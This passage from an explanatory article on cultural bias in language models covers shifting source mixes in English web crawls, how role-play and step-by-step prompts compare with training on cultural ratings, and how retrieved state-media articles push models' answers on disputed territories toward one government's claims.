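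More crawling can make this problem worse even in English, because a newer crawl can have a worse mix of sources than an older one. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the most recent jump to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, so the rise comes from changes in the number of pages, not from reclassified outlets. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33 to 82 percent. State media of all kinds make up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of pages on the English web.

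### Supplying context when someone asks

Adding context to the conversation is usually much cheaper than retraining a model. A user can state a location, a developer can write instructions, or software can retrieve relevant documents. Guo and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on the same models and questions as their training experiments, so the two approaches can be compared. One kind gave the model a role to play, and the other asked it to reason step by step.

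Changing the prompt sometimes raised scores more than training on the cultural ratings did. Asking Qwen to play a role raised its score on Chinese culture from 7.29 to 7.94, while training on the ratings raised it to 7.61. Asking Mistral to reason step by step raised its Chinese score from 3.53 to 4.37, while training raised it to only 3.61. But the role-playing prompt lowered Gemma's score on Arab culture from 5.33 to 4.07. After training on the ratings, Gemma scored 5.94 with the same prompt, so the extra data seems to have made it less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

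Agarwal and colleagues tried several prompts meant to draw out the models' knowledge of Indian culture and found negligible gains. On the map of values, by contrast, naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey results for most countries. Most of the models in the Indian study were much smaller than GPT-4o, so they may have had less knowledge of the culture. Prompts work best when a model has already learned the local answer, as with the Japanese pumpkins.

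Retrieval can supply knowledge that a model lacks, but the answer then depends heavily on which documents are retrieved. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about which country 251 disputed territories belong to. Four models from 2024 answered in the languages of the countries involved, using Wikipedia articles, state-media articles or no documents. Articles from one country's state media shifted the answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments often publish for foreign readers. A person who asked in Spanish could get a more one-sided answer from a country's English articles than from its Spanish ones.

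When the models retrieved documents from the state media of every country in a dispute, all four gave more consistent answers across languages. Their answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the study used as its standard of factual accuracy. That standard favors retrieval from Wikipedia, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the answers were worse. The choice of standard is less likely to explain why answers shifted toward the position of whichever government supplied the documents. This shift shows that local documents can replace an American default with a government's official position.

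A chatbot could avoid some of these problems by asking where the user lives or what kind of answer would help. None of these experiments tested that, and their scoring would penalize it. The norms test accepts only "yes", "no" or "neither", and the CARE judge compares each reply with a finished answer. If a user asked about wedding gifts and the model asked where the wedding was, it would score badly on such a test, even if its next reply was exactly what the user needed.
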